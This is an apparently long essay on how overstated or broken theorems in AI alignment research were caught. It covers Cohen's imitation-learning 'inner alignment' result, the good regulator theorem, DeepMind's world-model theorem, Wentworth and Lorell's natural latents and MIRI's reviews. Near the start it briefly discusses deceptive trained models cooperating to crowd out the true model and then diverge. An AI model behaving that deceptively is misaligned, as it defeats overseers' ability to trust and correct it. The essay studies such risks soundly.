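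Hubinger accepted the correction and put a note at the top of the comment withdrawing it. He still believed that most of the danger came from the ways gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, differs from perfect Bayesian updating. That difference is enough to make the post's title an overstatement, because the Forum's definition of inner alignment is about trained machine learning systems, and nobody trains them by keeping exact weights on a list of hypotheses that is sure to contain the truth. One could defend "formal solution" as meaning a solution within a formal model, and the post's first paragraph does warn that eliminating mesa-optimizers may not be easy in practice. Adding "for Bayesian imitators" to the title would have avoided the overstatement.

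Hubinger also worried that deceptive models might cooperate by all copying the true model until they had crowded it out, then all diverging from it at once. Cohen answered that this would not happen if α was low enough. The first guarantee supports that answer, except for a remaining risk of α/w, whether or not the models cooperate.

### The forum title and the journal version

The post still had its original title in August 2026. Cohen edited the text, but the marked changes concern how hard the mathematics is. The post first said that readers needed almost no background to follow the proofs. It now says this about most of the proofs, and a note explains some jargon. By October 2022, eight other posts and ten comments had linked to it. A later post, *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, has a full title that asks whether inner alignment is now solved. Its author admits choosing a bold title to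 get people to read about the research the post describes.

In May 2021 Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, linked to Cohen's post in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* but described most work on inner alignment as informal or semi-formal. He named a little work on minimal circuits (the smallest circuits that can perform a given task) as the one notable exception, and did not include Cohen's theorem.

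Shah's newsletter on alignment research summarized the paper more carefully. Shah posted a draft as a comment under the post, then rewrote the paragraph after Cohen pointed out that the number of models the learner keeps need not fall over time, although the models do come to agree. The issue that linked to the post is dated February 24, so the author had checked the summary within days of the announcement and before subscribers saw it.

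Cohen, Hutter and Nanda are more generous to earlier researchers in the refereed version, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2022. In the 2021 abstract, they had criticized existing work for considering only environments that restart, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash, "conveniently limiting the significance of any mistake". In the journal abstract, they credit that work with giving formal guidance for such environments and claim only that none exists for environments that don't restart. They also added a paragraph on the main weaknesses of their approach and an extreme case that resembles Christiano's example. Referees may have asked for these changes, or Cohen may have had the forum thread in mind.

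However, the journal abstract adds a claim that was not in the 2021 abstract. Its last sentence suggests that, if the unlikely events count as "dangerous", the imitator would be relatively "safe". The quotation marks and the word "relatively" soften the claim, but a reader could easily take it to cover the one-in-a-million accidents that engineers worry about. Over a thousand steps, the theorem's limit for those accidents is far above 1.

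Refereeing cannot explain why the two titles differ, because the paper was already called *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* when Cohen announced it on the forum as a solution to inner alignment.

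## The good regulator theorem, published in a journal and corrected on a forum

Cohen's overstated title appeared on a forum but not in the journal, whereas Conant and Ashby (1970) overstated the good regulator theorem in the title of their journal article, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. The fullest correction appeared on the Alignment Forum half a century later.

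Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. If their title were true, any AI capable of controlling something would have to be a model of it, and people might be able to learn what the AI knew by inspecting it. According to a footnote, Ashby communicated the article to the *International Journal of Systems Science*, so it is unclear whether anyone else refereed it.

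### A regulator that ignores the weather

The *system* is whatever the regulator has to cope with, such as the weather around a greenhouse, and S is its state. The *regulator* responds with an action R, such as turning on a heater. Together, S and R determine the *outcome* Z, which here is the temperature inside. Conant and Ashby call regulation successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

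H(Z) = the sum over all outcomes z of p(z) × log₂(1/p(z)).

It is zero when the outcome is certain. In the greenhouse below, the three kinds of weather are equally likely, and the cooler switches off at 20°.

| Weather | Heater | Nothing | Cooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 10° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 20° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather always gets 20°, so the entropy is zero. Suppose instead that in cold weather it tosses a coin between the heater and nothing. The temperature is then 20° five times out of six and 10° otherwise, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. (The numbers match an example in Alfred Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a forum post from November 2024.)

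The proof generalises this. If a regulator randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common. An optimal regulator therefore randomises only between actions with the same outcome, such as doing nothing and running the cooler in mild weather. Conant and Ashby call this randomising unnecessary complexity. Their theorem is that the simplest optimal regulators avoid it by following a fixed mapping from each state of the system to a single action.

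A regulator that runs the cooler in both mild and hot weather also satisfies the theorem, although nobody could tell from its action whether the weather was mild or hot. If the greenhouse also has shutters that keep it at 15° in any weather, closing them every day gives an entropy of zero. "Always close the shutters" is a fixed mapping, so this regulator is a model of the weather by Conant and Ashby's definition, even though it ignores the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good temperature. Harwood repeats an example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

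In their abstract, Conant and Ashby claim that a regulator as successful and simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". An isomorphism normally preserves structure in both directions, so an observer could work out the weather from the action. They add a corollary that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, although the theorem is about a finished regulator and does not cover learning.

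Conant and Ashby were franker in the body of the article. They found so many possible definitions of "model" and "isomorphism" that an author could apparently assert almost anything, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They thought their own definition was natural enough to deserve a theorem. They also conceded that some optimal regulators are not models. This contradicts the "every" in the title, so a careful reader in 1970 could have found the overstatement without checking any mathematics.

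### Decades of citations

Few later writers kept these qualifications. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, an entry in an online dictionary of cybernetics, states that every good regulator of a system "must be (contain)" a model of it. Adding "contain" goes further, because a regulator that contains a model has a part that somebody could look for. The entry also gives a version by Klaus Krippendorff, in which any regulator that can limit a system's fluctuations must be or have a representation of it. Neither version mentions entropy or is limited to the simplest regulators.

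The neuroscientist Chris Frith and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger cited the theorem in an argument about conscience. They reasoned that a person who wants to avoid punishment is trying to regulate society's behaviour, and so needs an internal model of what society wants. That may well be true, but the theorem adds very little support. The Santa Fe Institute later reprinted the article among its foundational papers in complexity science, with an introduction, *Requisite Complexity*, by the physicist James Crutchfield. The article had over 1,700 citations by the time Harwood wrote.

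People who tried to check the theorem had trouble finding out what it was. Harwood looked in some control theory textbooks and found no explanation, then came across a request for a rigorous proof that had gone unanswered on a question-and-answer site for five years. The best existing guide was 44 pages long, and the first 15 covered mappings and conditional probability. *Some remarks on regulator theorems no one asked for* is by a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked. The student asked a friend and a teacher there about this family of results. Neither recognised it, and the teacher thought it was probably little known because it was trivial. One forum reader suspected that people had read the confident title, seen the number of citations and assumed that somebody else had checked the theorem.

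The first clear public objection seems to have come from the mathematician John Baez in a 2016 blog post, 46 years after the article was published and five years before the Alignment Forum took it up. Baez got stuck on the article's notation and unclear hypotheses, and worked out a version of what the theorem might have been. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025), presented at a conference on artificial life, credits the objection to Baez's post and a forum post by John Wentworth. It names no journal article that had made the objection, so there may not have been one. The paper's own theorem uses a different notion of a model, which depends on how an observer interprets the agent.

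### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth published *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* in February 2021, calling the journal article's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" Wentworth had seen on a mathematics paper. Wentworth objected to the article's definition of a model, and also objected that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, leaving it nothing to work out.

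Wentworth's repair gives the regulator only some evidence X, such as a barometer reading, from which one can calculate the probability of each kind of weather. It also replaces the goal of low entropy with high expected utility. If two readings imply the same probabilities, the regulator faces the same decision after both, and the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action. It behaves as if it had calculated the probabilities and then discarded the reading. But it might be using a lookup table from readings to actions, and the regulator that always closes the shutters still qualifies.

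Wentworth wasn't sure whether this step also worked for entropy, where the best action after one reading can depend on what the regulator does after another. Harwood later proved that it does, in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, and stressed that the result describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. Harwood first listed an assumption that the proof didn't need, then corrected the post. A commenter objected that an ordinary thermostat regulates a room by reacting to its temperature, without modelling anything, and falls outside all these theorems. Harwood accepted that the setup was a toy model. Conant and Ashby had called this kind of feedback primitive, yet claimed that their theorem covered it.

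Wentworth gave the regulator a limited memory and let it learn its task late so that he could draw conclusions about what is inside it. Suppose the regulator gets a weather report in the morning and can't look at it again, so it keeps a note, M. At night it learns which crop is in the greenhouse and decides whether to turn on the heat. There are four possible reports. A frost warning on the radio and one in the newspaper each mean a 90% chance of frost, a mixed report means 50%, and a mild one means 10%.

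If the crop is always tomatoes, which are worth heating when the chance of frost is above 30%, the note only has to record whether to heat. But suppose the crop might instead be cabbages, which are worth heating only above 70%. The regulator should then heat either crop after a frost warning, but only tomatoes after a mixed report, so its note must distinguish three cases. The note doesn't need to record whether the warning came from the radio or the newspaper, and shouldn't if memory is scarce.

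The general proof follows the same steps. Recording a difference between two reports that imply the same probabilities would waste memory. Wentworth assumes that if two reports imply different probabilities, at least one task the regulator might face calls for different actions, so the note must distinguish them. The possible notes therefore match the possible sets of probabilities one for one, and in that sense the note is a model. The conclusion depends on four conditions: optimal decisions, information that arrives in two stages, the smallest memory that still allows optimal decisions, and a wide enough range of possible tasks.

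This is a real improvement, but the "model" may still be very thin. A note reading 1, 2 or 3 is enough for the greenhouse, and an observer would need to know what each report meant to interpret it. An observer who saw everything the regulator did still could not work out the figure of 50%, because the regulator would act the same way if a mixed report meant 40% or 60%. Wentworth's conclusion that the model "definitely has to store exactly the posterior" (the probabilities given the evidence) is therefore a little too strong if we take "store" literally. A commenter made the related point that quite different systems can lead to the same M. The theorem also does not require the regulator to represent how the weather works. It covers only regulators that are exactly optimal and have no memory to spare. A regulator with more memory could copy the whole report.

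One enthusiastic reader, who admitted to lacking "the mathematical chops to evaluate it as math", took the theorem as support for the view that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. That may be true, but training doesn't guarantee optimal decisions or minimal memory. Wentworth replied that the reader's more detailed reasoning was basically correct, though applying the theorem to any particular network would take some careful setup.

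Another forum critique introduced its own proof error. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (August 2022) rightly points out that, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a constant function is isomorphic to anything. It then offers a stronger version of their theorem, in which every optimal regulator, not just the simplest, follows a fixed mapping from the system's state. The greenhouse is a counterexample. In mild weather, a regulator could do nothing on even dates and run the cooler on odd ones. It would always get 20°, but its action would depend on the date as well as the weather. Conant and Ashby had included the word "simplest" to exclude such cases.

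### World models in general agents

In *General agents need world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a result much closer to the claim in the 1970 title. The paper appeared in the refereed proceedings of ICML, a large machine learning conference. They discuss the good regulator theorem, cite Wentworth's post on regulators that do the same thing in every state, and deny that following a fixed rule is meaningful evidence of having a model. They define a world model as a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each next state.

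The agent in the theorem is given a goal and then acts in an environment with finitely many states. It sees the whole environment and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The regret condition requires that, for every goal of depth at most n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

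Richens and colleagues extract the model by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a button opens a door on 70% of presses. The agent will press it ten times and must choose between two goals: having the door open at most r times, or having it open more than r times. It commits to a goal with an early action, which shows the observer its choice. With r = 6, the door opens more than r times with probability 65%, so an optimal agent picks that goal. With r = 7, the door opens at most r times with probability 62%, so the agent switches to the other goal. An observer who sees the switch at seven out of ten can infer that the probability is near 0.7. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a model of the whole environment without inspecting the agent's internals.

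An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent in the door example, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires goals about 4,200 sub-goals deep. An imperfect agent must also keep δ from growing as the goals get longer, which is a demanding condition. If it fails at one in every thousand sub-goals that the best agent would have achieved, its relative chance of success shrinks as 0.999ⁿ, and the guaranteed error never falls below about 0.03.

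Rare events are harder still. For a transition with a one-in-a-million chance, even an optimal agent must handle goals about two million sub-goals deep before the error is guaranteed to be no larger than that chance. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not need to learn such transitions. But they also suggest that people could use the extracted models to make agents safer, and accuracy about rare accidents could matter most for that purpose.

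They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This is encouraging evidence that the method works on agents that fail completely on some goals, at least in a very small environment.

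The referees apparently missed a minor slip in the overview of the proof. Richens and colleagues give the median number of successes in n trials as P(n + 1) rounded down, which is a formula for the most likely number. With ten trials and a 7% chance of success, the formula gives 0 and the median is 1. The two values never differ by more than one, so the slip hardly affects the method's accuracy.

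Richens and colleagues overstate the paper's other theorem when they summarise it. The theorem shows that the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate goals places no numerical limits on any single transition probability. They conclude that no procedure can "even partially determine" the probabilities from such an agent's policy. But if an optimal agent presses the left of two buttons when asked to open a door immediately, that button must be at least as likely to work as the other. An observer therefore learns how the two probabilities compare, which is partial information about them.

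### What readers made of "need"

Richens and colleagues write in their section on limitations that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. A reader could easily take the title to mean that an agent has to build a model and plan with it, and the paper's heading "No model-free path to general agents" also encourages a stronger reading. In machine learning, a model-free method trains an agent to act without training an explicit model of its environment. The theorem does not rule out building a general agent that way, but it implies that the agent's behaviour would still contain the information in such a model. A blog post about the paper, titled *No World Model, No General AI*, says the researchers showed that learning a world model is necessary for general agents. That closely follows the paper's own wording, but a reader could still conclude that model-free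 training can't work.

A later version of the paper is titled *General Agents Contain World Models*, and one of the authors now lists it under that title. The official ICML record still has "need" instead of "contain". "Contain" is closer to the theorem because it doesn't suggest that the agent uses the model.

Forum readers have mostly explained and extended the work. *Summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post about an earlier theorem by two of the same authors, renamed that theorem the "Causal Good Regulator Theorem". The forum post *How much information does an optimal policy contain* explains that "general" in the 2025 title means the agent must be good at an unusual set of goals, which involve attempting each transition many times and keeping count.

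The same post summarises a paper on agents with a more ordinary goal, maximising a fixed reward. Someone who knows nothing about the environment and then sees an optimal policy learns log₂(number of actions) bits for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas fully describing the environment takes up to 1,900 separate probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at one task while its behaviour reveals very little about the world. The authors were reluctant to call even this information a world model, because they hadn't shown that it has the right structure inside the agent.

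Academic readers have also built on the theorem. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act at random or see only part of their environment, and uses the newer verb. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that policies "can be viewed as implicitly containing" a model. The theorem seems to have drawn no substantial criticism so far on the forums or in academic papers, but it has been public for only about eighteen months.

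## Natural abstraction theorems: an outside audit and a broken proof

While John Wentworth was repairing the good regulator theorem, he was also developing theorems about whether different minds in the same world end up with the same concepts. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that they mostly do. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to track the cat's position and direction, but not each of its hairs, because noise washes out a hair's effect before it could matter to the mouse. The same is true for other creatures near the cat, so they should learn to track the same few things. If AI systems do this too, people might find familiar concepts inside them. Outside readers have since found an overstatement and a proof error in this work.

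### The telephone theorem

The overstatement came up in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), an audit by the alignment researchers Chan, Lang and Jenner. They met Wentworth to check their understanding, sent him a draft, and wrote full proofs of two theorems that he had only sketched. They also split the hypothesis into nine smaller claims and asked which ones the theorems supported.

One of the two is the telephone theorem, named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₁ be the original message and Mₙ what the nth player hears. P(M₁ | Mₙ) gives a probability for every possible original message, and is the best estimate anyone could make from what the nth player heard. According to the theorem, this estimate stops changing in the limit of an infinitely long line. The proof is short. Information about the original can only fall along the line, and it can't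 fall below zero, so it levels off. After that, each retelling loses almost no information, and the estimate hardly changes.

In a later project update, Wentworth summarised the theorem as showing that information is "either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". He added that only quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system can conserve information perfectly. But suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and players get it wrong 10% of the time at the first retelling, 1% at the second, 0.1% at the third and so on. The chance that a player has heard the original message falls from 90% to 89.2% and then 89.12%, but never drops below 89.1%. Most of the information is therefore never lost, even though no two players' estimates are exactly equal.

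The auditors made the general point in an appendix that opens with an *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*. They noted that Wentworth certainly knew about it, since his original post has a section on it. The project update left the point out, so anyone who learned the theorem from the update would probably have missed it.

Wentworth had also cited the theorem as showing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary", meaning one with few numbers. But the theorem doesn't limit the summary's size. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem holds and the "summary" is the entire message. Elsewhere he called the low-dimension claim "now basically proven" while conceding that he hadn't yet addressed the summary's dimension, which, as the auditors pointed out, was the subject of the claim.

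### What else the audit found

The central claim of the hypothesis is that different minds learn the same abstractions, but no theorem implied this. The theorems also didn't show that abstractions come as separate concepts. People treat a gear's rotation speed and temperature as two things, but the mathematics picked out all the widely shared information about the gear at once. It gave no reason to prefer speed and temperature to some mixture of them.

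The auditors found three further gaps between the theorems and the way people used them:

- Information theory ignores how hard information is to read. An encrypted message contains everything in the original, but two minds that store the same facts in mutually unreadable codes don't share concepts in any useful sense.
- The definitions depend on how one divides up the world. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, either particle's position reveals which side. If a physicist describes the pair by its centre and the distance between the particles, the distance no longer reveals the side.
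- The theorems concern infinite limits. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes it out long before it reaches another galaxy.

Some of the proofs were also missing. Wentworth had published only rough sketches for two newer definitions of abstraction, and the auditors could not be sure that the claims were provable. In 2022 he had announced a proof of another result, but he told the auditors privately that the proof was wrong and that he now thought the result was 80% likely to be false. They were therefore unconvinced by his estimate that the core theory was "80% nailed down". They still thought the research worthwhile and, based on examples and experiments rather than theorems, found many of its claims plausible.

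Wentworth accepted most of this in the comments. He wrote of the "basically proven" passage that he had been "a bit overexcited at the time and made too strong a claim". He had assumed from experience with physics that exact constraints would be low-dimensional, and now thought this was arguably false in general. He agreed with the points about codes and infinite limits, and was already working on both. He disagreed about dividing up the world, arguing that physical locality gives a strongly preferred way to do it.

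He also defended his informal style. He argued that formality helps only when it is the right kind, and that academics often add the wrong kind to make their work easier to defend. He saw little need to help people find mistakes in places where he already expected the formal details to change. That is a sensible way to explore, but the telephone theorem was public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote out a full proof, and until then readers had only the summaries. One of the auditors later explained that they wrote the post partly because many junior researchers seemed excited about the work and some were too optimistic about its progress.

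### Natural latents and a $500 bounty

Wentworth's later work with David Lorell moved from infinite limits to finite systems and approximate results. A *latent* is a variable an agent uses to explain its observations, as temperature explains the behaviour of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that once you know the latent, knowing one observation doesn't help you predict the others. *Redundancy* means you can work out the latent from any one observation. For two distant parts of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature meets both conditions, at least approximately.

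Redundancy of a latent Λ across two observations, X₁ and X₂, has two versions, and the difference between them led to the broken proof. The *stochastic* version requires only that each observation add little information about Λ once the other is known. The *deterministic* version requires each observation alone to nearly determine Λ.

Suppose Λ is the bias of a coin, and each observation is a batch of 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation is exact. After one batch, the second adds about half a bit of information about the bias, so the stochastic error is modest. But no batch can determine every decimal place of the bias, so the deterministic error is infinite. We could instead let Λ record only whether the coin favors heads, which either batch almost always determines. But this makes mediation worse, because two batches from a coin that favors heads still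 tend to have similar proportions of heads.

Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with errors of similar size. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. No one claimed it, and on August 22 they closed the bounty by posting their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on it. The proof relied on a theorem they had posted the day before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*.

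### The resampling theorem

In a hypothetical building with two fire alarms, the good one, X₁, rings only for fires, and the cheap one, X₂, also rings for burnt toast. On any day, fire and burnt toast each have the same small probability c, and they never happen together. The latent Λ is whether there is a fire.

We *resample* the latent from the cheap alarm by replacing the truth with a new record, Λ′, based on that alarm alone. When the alarm rings, fire and toast are equally likely, so we toss a coin to decide whether to record "fire". When it is silent, we record "no fire". Since Λ′ depends only on the cheap alarm, the good alarm adds no further information about it, and one of the two redundancy errors is exactly zero. The other error is how much the cheap alarm adds about Λ′ once we know the good one. If both original errors are at most ε, the theorem is supposed to guarantee that this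 error is at most 9ε.

Wentworth and Lorell measured these errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is the average cost of predicting with Q when the true probabilities are P. It is an awkward measure to reason with because it does not behave like a distance. The divergence from A to C can be far greater than those from A to B and from B to C put together.

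They tried to get around this in three steps. First, they replaced the latent with a blank most of the time, which shrinks every error by the same factor, and concluded that it was enough to prove the theorem for tiny errors. Then they argued that for tiny errors the divergence is approximately 2 × the sum of (√P − √Q)², which does come from an ordinary distance. Finally, they bounded the distance between two distributions by going through two intermediate ones. Each of the three distances along the way is at most √(ε/2), so the total is at most 3√(ε/2), and doubling its square gives 9ε.

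Jeremy Gillen, one of the first commenters, wrote that the shrinking step "feels like magic" and that he was "kinda suspicious of it", but that everything else made sense.

### How two readers broke it

Gillen and Alfred Harwood, who later generalised the good regulator theorem, had planned to try for the bounty as a project with the research group Dovetail. They write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) that the proof appeared just before they started, so they decided to study it and improve the bound instead. After about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw, then spent several more days confirming it.

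They found the counterexample before they found the flaw in the proof. They had checked the proof carefully and felt confident of every step, but wanted numerical evidence that a bound tighter than 9 was possible. Their program found a case where the new error was more than 10 times the larger of the original errors. Gillen was "totally convinced it was a numerical error" and spent a full day looking for the bug. They then recalculated with software that keeps many more digits, and the violation remained. That software turned out to have a bug that occasionally dropped precision, and they later switched to another program.

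In the comments under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell admitted that they had seen similar cases in their own searches and had also attributed them to numerical error. Four people had therefore seen numerical evidence against the theorem and at first trusted the proof instead.

The alarms show why the mistake was easy to make. When the cheap alarm rings, which has probability 2c, the good alarm settles an even question, worth one bit. The original errors are therefore 2c bits and zero. Now suppose the toast burns and the coin says "fire". Someone who has heard only the good alarm's silence gives that record a probability of about c/2, and the KL divergence charges heavily for such a surprise. The new error works out at about c × (½ log₂(1/c) + 0.22) bits, so it exceeds the larger original error by a factor of

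¼ log₂(1/c) + 0.11.

This factor is 2.6 if fires happen one day in a thousand, 5.1 if they happen one day in a million, and 10.1 if they happen one day in a trillion. It grows without limit as c shrinks. The theorem requires every combination of events to have a nonzero probability, but giving the impossible combinations a probability far smaller than c barely changes these figures. These violations depend on extremely small probabilities, where ordinary computer arithmetic is least reliable. One of the published counterexamples used a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰.

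### The step that failed

Gillen and Harwood traced the problem to the approximation in the second step, which they illustrated with two distributions over two outcomes. P gives the outcomes probabilities zp and 1 − zp, and Q gives them zq and 1 − zq. As z goes to zero, so does the gap between √P and √Q, which the proof took as permission to ignore the higher-order terms. For the first outcome, the next term in the expansion of the logarithm is

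⅓ × ((√(zq) − √(zp)) / √(zp))³ = ⅓ × ((√q − √p) / √p)³.

The z cancels, so if q is four times p, the neglected term is ⅓ however small z becomes. The approximation requires the ratio of Q to P to be close to 1 for every outcome, but the shrinking step reduces both probabilities by the same factor, which doesn't change their ratio.

The authors first replied that the proof multiplies this term by P, which does go to zero, so the flaw might not be fatal. But the divergence itself goes to zero just as fast. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, the approximation gives 0.2z and the true value (with natural logarithms) is about 0.161z, so the approximation stays 24% too high. When q is far smaller than p, the approximation is too low. If q is a ten-thousandth of p, it is less than a quarter of the true divergence, and the ratio of the true divergence to the approximation grows without limit as q shrinks further.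 No fixed bound, including 9, can therefore hold. Gillen was nearly right to suspect the shrinking step, since its algebra was correct but it did not produce the conditions that the next step needed.

Wentworth and Lorell set aside the day to investigate and posted updates as they went. They ran the code and accepted the flaw, which had gone uncorrected for about eight weeks. They also found that they could make the violation increasingly severe by changing the parameters. They were soon more than 80% confident that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

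The theorem was easier to refute because it contained a number. If the authors had claimed only that the error stays similar in size, they could have replied that a ratio of 10 was similar enough. Their own numerical search had seemed to support the theorem, since the worst case it found was about 4 times the sum of the original errors. In the alarm example, the ratio exceeds 4 only when fires occur on fewer than about one day in 50,000.

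### A replacement with a different measure

The authors tested a broad conjecture numerically and found it false. With help from a language model, they then proved a narrower result for the KL divergence. If we force both redundancy conditions on the original distribution, one after the other, the total error is at most the sum of the two separate errors. For the alarms, this total is about 1.7c bits, within the limit of 2c. The crucial difference from the broken theorem is that this result averages over what actually happened, where burnt toast is never a fire, instead of over the made-up records.

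On October 31, Lorell posted *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which opens by crediting Gillen and Harwood with showing that the first theorem was wrong. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average. The penalty for a surprising outcome is at most one bit, because the average gives each outcome at least half the probability that either distribution gave it. The square root of the divergence is a true distance, so the three-leg argument works without approximation. Lorell proved that after resampling, each error is at most five times the sum of the three original errors. In the alarm example, the new redundancy error is about 0.9 times the original, however rare fires are.

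This measure is not obviously the right one. A commenter argued that the KL divergence belongs in the theory because it measures how much worse a mind predicts when it uses the wrong model, and that this loss is the reason to expect minds to prefer natural latents at all. Lorell was unsure whether to switch and wanted a better justification for the choice. Another commenter had an AI model write a program to search for counterexamples. The program found none, but the commenter admitted not having read the code, and the history of the first theorem is a good reason not to rely on such searches.

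### Which results depended on it

The proof that closed the bounty failed. Wentworth had told a reader that the resampling step was "load bearing". The post with the proof now opens with a note that a step was invalid and that the authors couldn't repair it. They also reversed the announcement on the bounty page. The resampling post still claimed a proof after the refutation, with the correction in the comments.

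The conjecture might still have been true, even though resampling was a bad way to find a deterministic latent. Fire is already a good one for the two alarms, because the good alarm determines it exactly and the cheap one leaves only 2c bits of uncertainty about it.

The core theorems in the September 2025 paper survived because they rest on a simpler argument that doesn't use resampling. If one latent accounts for everything that two observations share, and you can work out a second latent from either observation alone, then the first latent must determine the second. So an agent whose latent is natural can be sure that its latent is a function of any other agent's latent, if the two agents make the same predictions and the other agent's latent also accounts for everything the observations share.

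The broken proof had affected the paper's scope, however. Wentworth and Lorell's version of March 2025 used stochastic latents, which gave weaker guarantees and required an awkward caveat throughout. They explain in the forum version of *Natural Latents* that they switched to deterministic latents because they believed they had proved that doing so would lose nothing. According to an update there, the proof had a fatal flaw. *Natural Latents* also gives the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent between two batches of 500 rolls. But 500 rolls can't determine the bias to every decimal place, so the error is infinite under the deterministic definition. A suitably rounded bias might work, but Wentworth and Lorell needed the missing theorem to guarantee that rounding works in general.

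The bounty contributed to the refutation only indirectly, by attracting two people with the right skills to the problem. It offered money for a proof, not for finding a mistake in one, and it had closed before they began. They then spent months trying to prove the conjecture themselves. In January 2026 Gillen and Harwood reported that in the worst case they could find, the best deterministic error was about 1.82 times the best stochastic error. They had hoped to prove the conjecture using three simple latents: a constant, a copy of the first observation and a copy of the second. A commenter ruled this out with two random bit strings whose first halves are identical. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, but all three simple latents have large errors.

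### A proof by machine

Gillen and Harwood had suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the conjecture within a year or two. Seven months later, on August 11, 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, after about a month of work with AI models. Lorell proved that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. A reader who had already written a separate formal version of the conjecture connected Lorell's proof to it, confirming that Lorell had proved the intended statement.

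Lean would almost certainly have caught the error that went unnoticed in August 2025, because a Lean proof has to justify dropping the higher-order terms. Lean can't settle, however, whether 1,771 counts as "similar in size". With that constant, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error below about 18 bits, which is useless for most purposes. Readers of the announcement later reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96. One of them also showed that it can't be lower than about 1.948, so the 1.82 from the earlier numerical search was too low.

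Lorell didn't write the proof out in prose, joking that it was unfit for "even impolite human company". He hopes for a shorter proof that people can follow. Until someone finds one, readers will have to wait to work through each step, as Gillen and Harwood did, to see whether the bound could be tighter.

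## Academic referees invited to judge MIRI's work

Gillen and Harwood checked a proof on their own initiative because they wanted to improve on it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had to recruit academics to review some results from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before deciding on a grant. MIRI, a nonprofit, had turned to full-time technical research in 2013 but remained outside academia. A philosophy journal later rejected a MIRI paper on decision theory, and one of the journal's referees put most of his report online. The foundation's reviews are also public, as are the replies from MIRI and the forums.

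### What the foundation asked

Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether MIRI's research deserved more money, whereas a new journal for alignment research pays reviewers to judge papers for publication. MIRI sent five results from the previous eighteen months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favoured work by newer staff, partly to show what further hires might contribute.

One of the five results was a program that lets a proof checker reason about its own proofs. The other four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to work out, such as that a very distant digit of pi is a 7.

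The foundation recruited eight reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, but its paper-by-paper count adds up to only seven reviews. Two of its four technical advisers also read each of the first four papers. No outsider reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because it was not yet written up and MIRI had asked for confidentiality.

*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a detailed reply by MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), reprints the email in which the foundation told MIRI what it planned to ask the reviewers. The academics had to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved the understanding of reasoning when time for deduction is limited. The foundation left it to its own advisers to judge whether the results would make AI safer.

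The foundation also asked Soares to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them. For one paper he gave a 60% chance to "meh" and 20% each to "good" and "bad", expecting most reviewers to find the mathematics correct but the purpose unclear. MIRI expected lukewarm reviews whether or not it had made real progress. If that expectation was right, such reviews were weak evidence about its progress.

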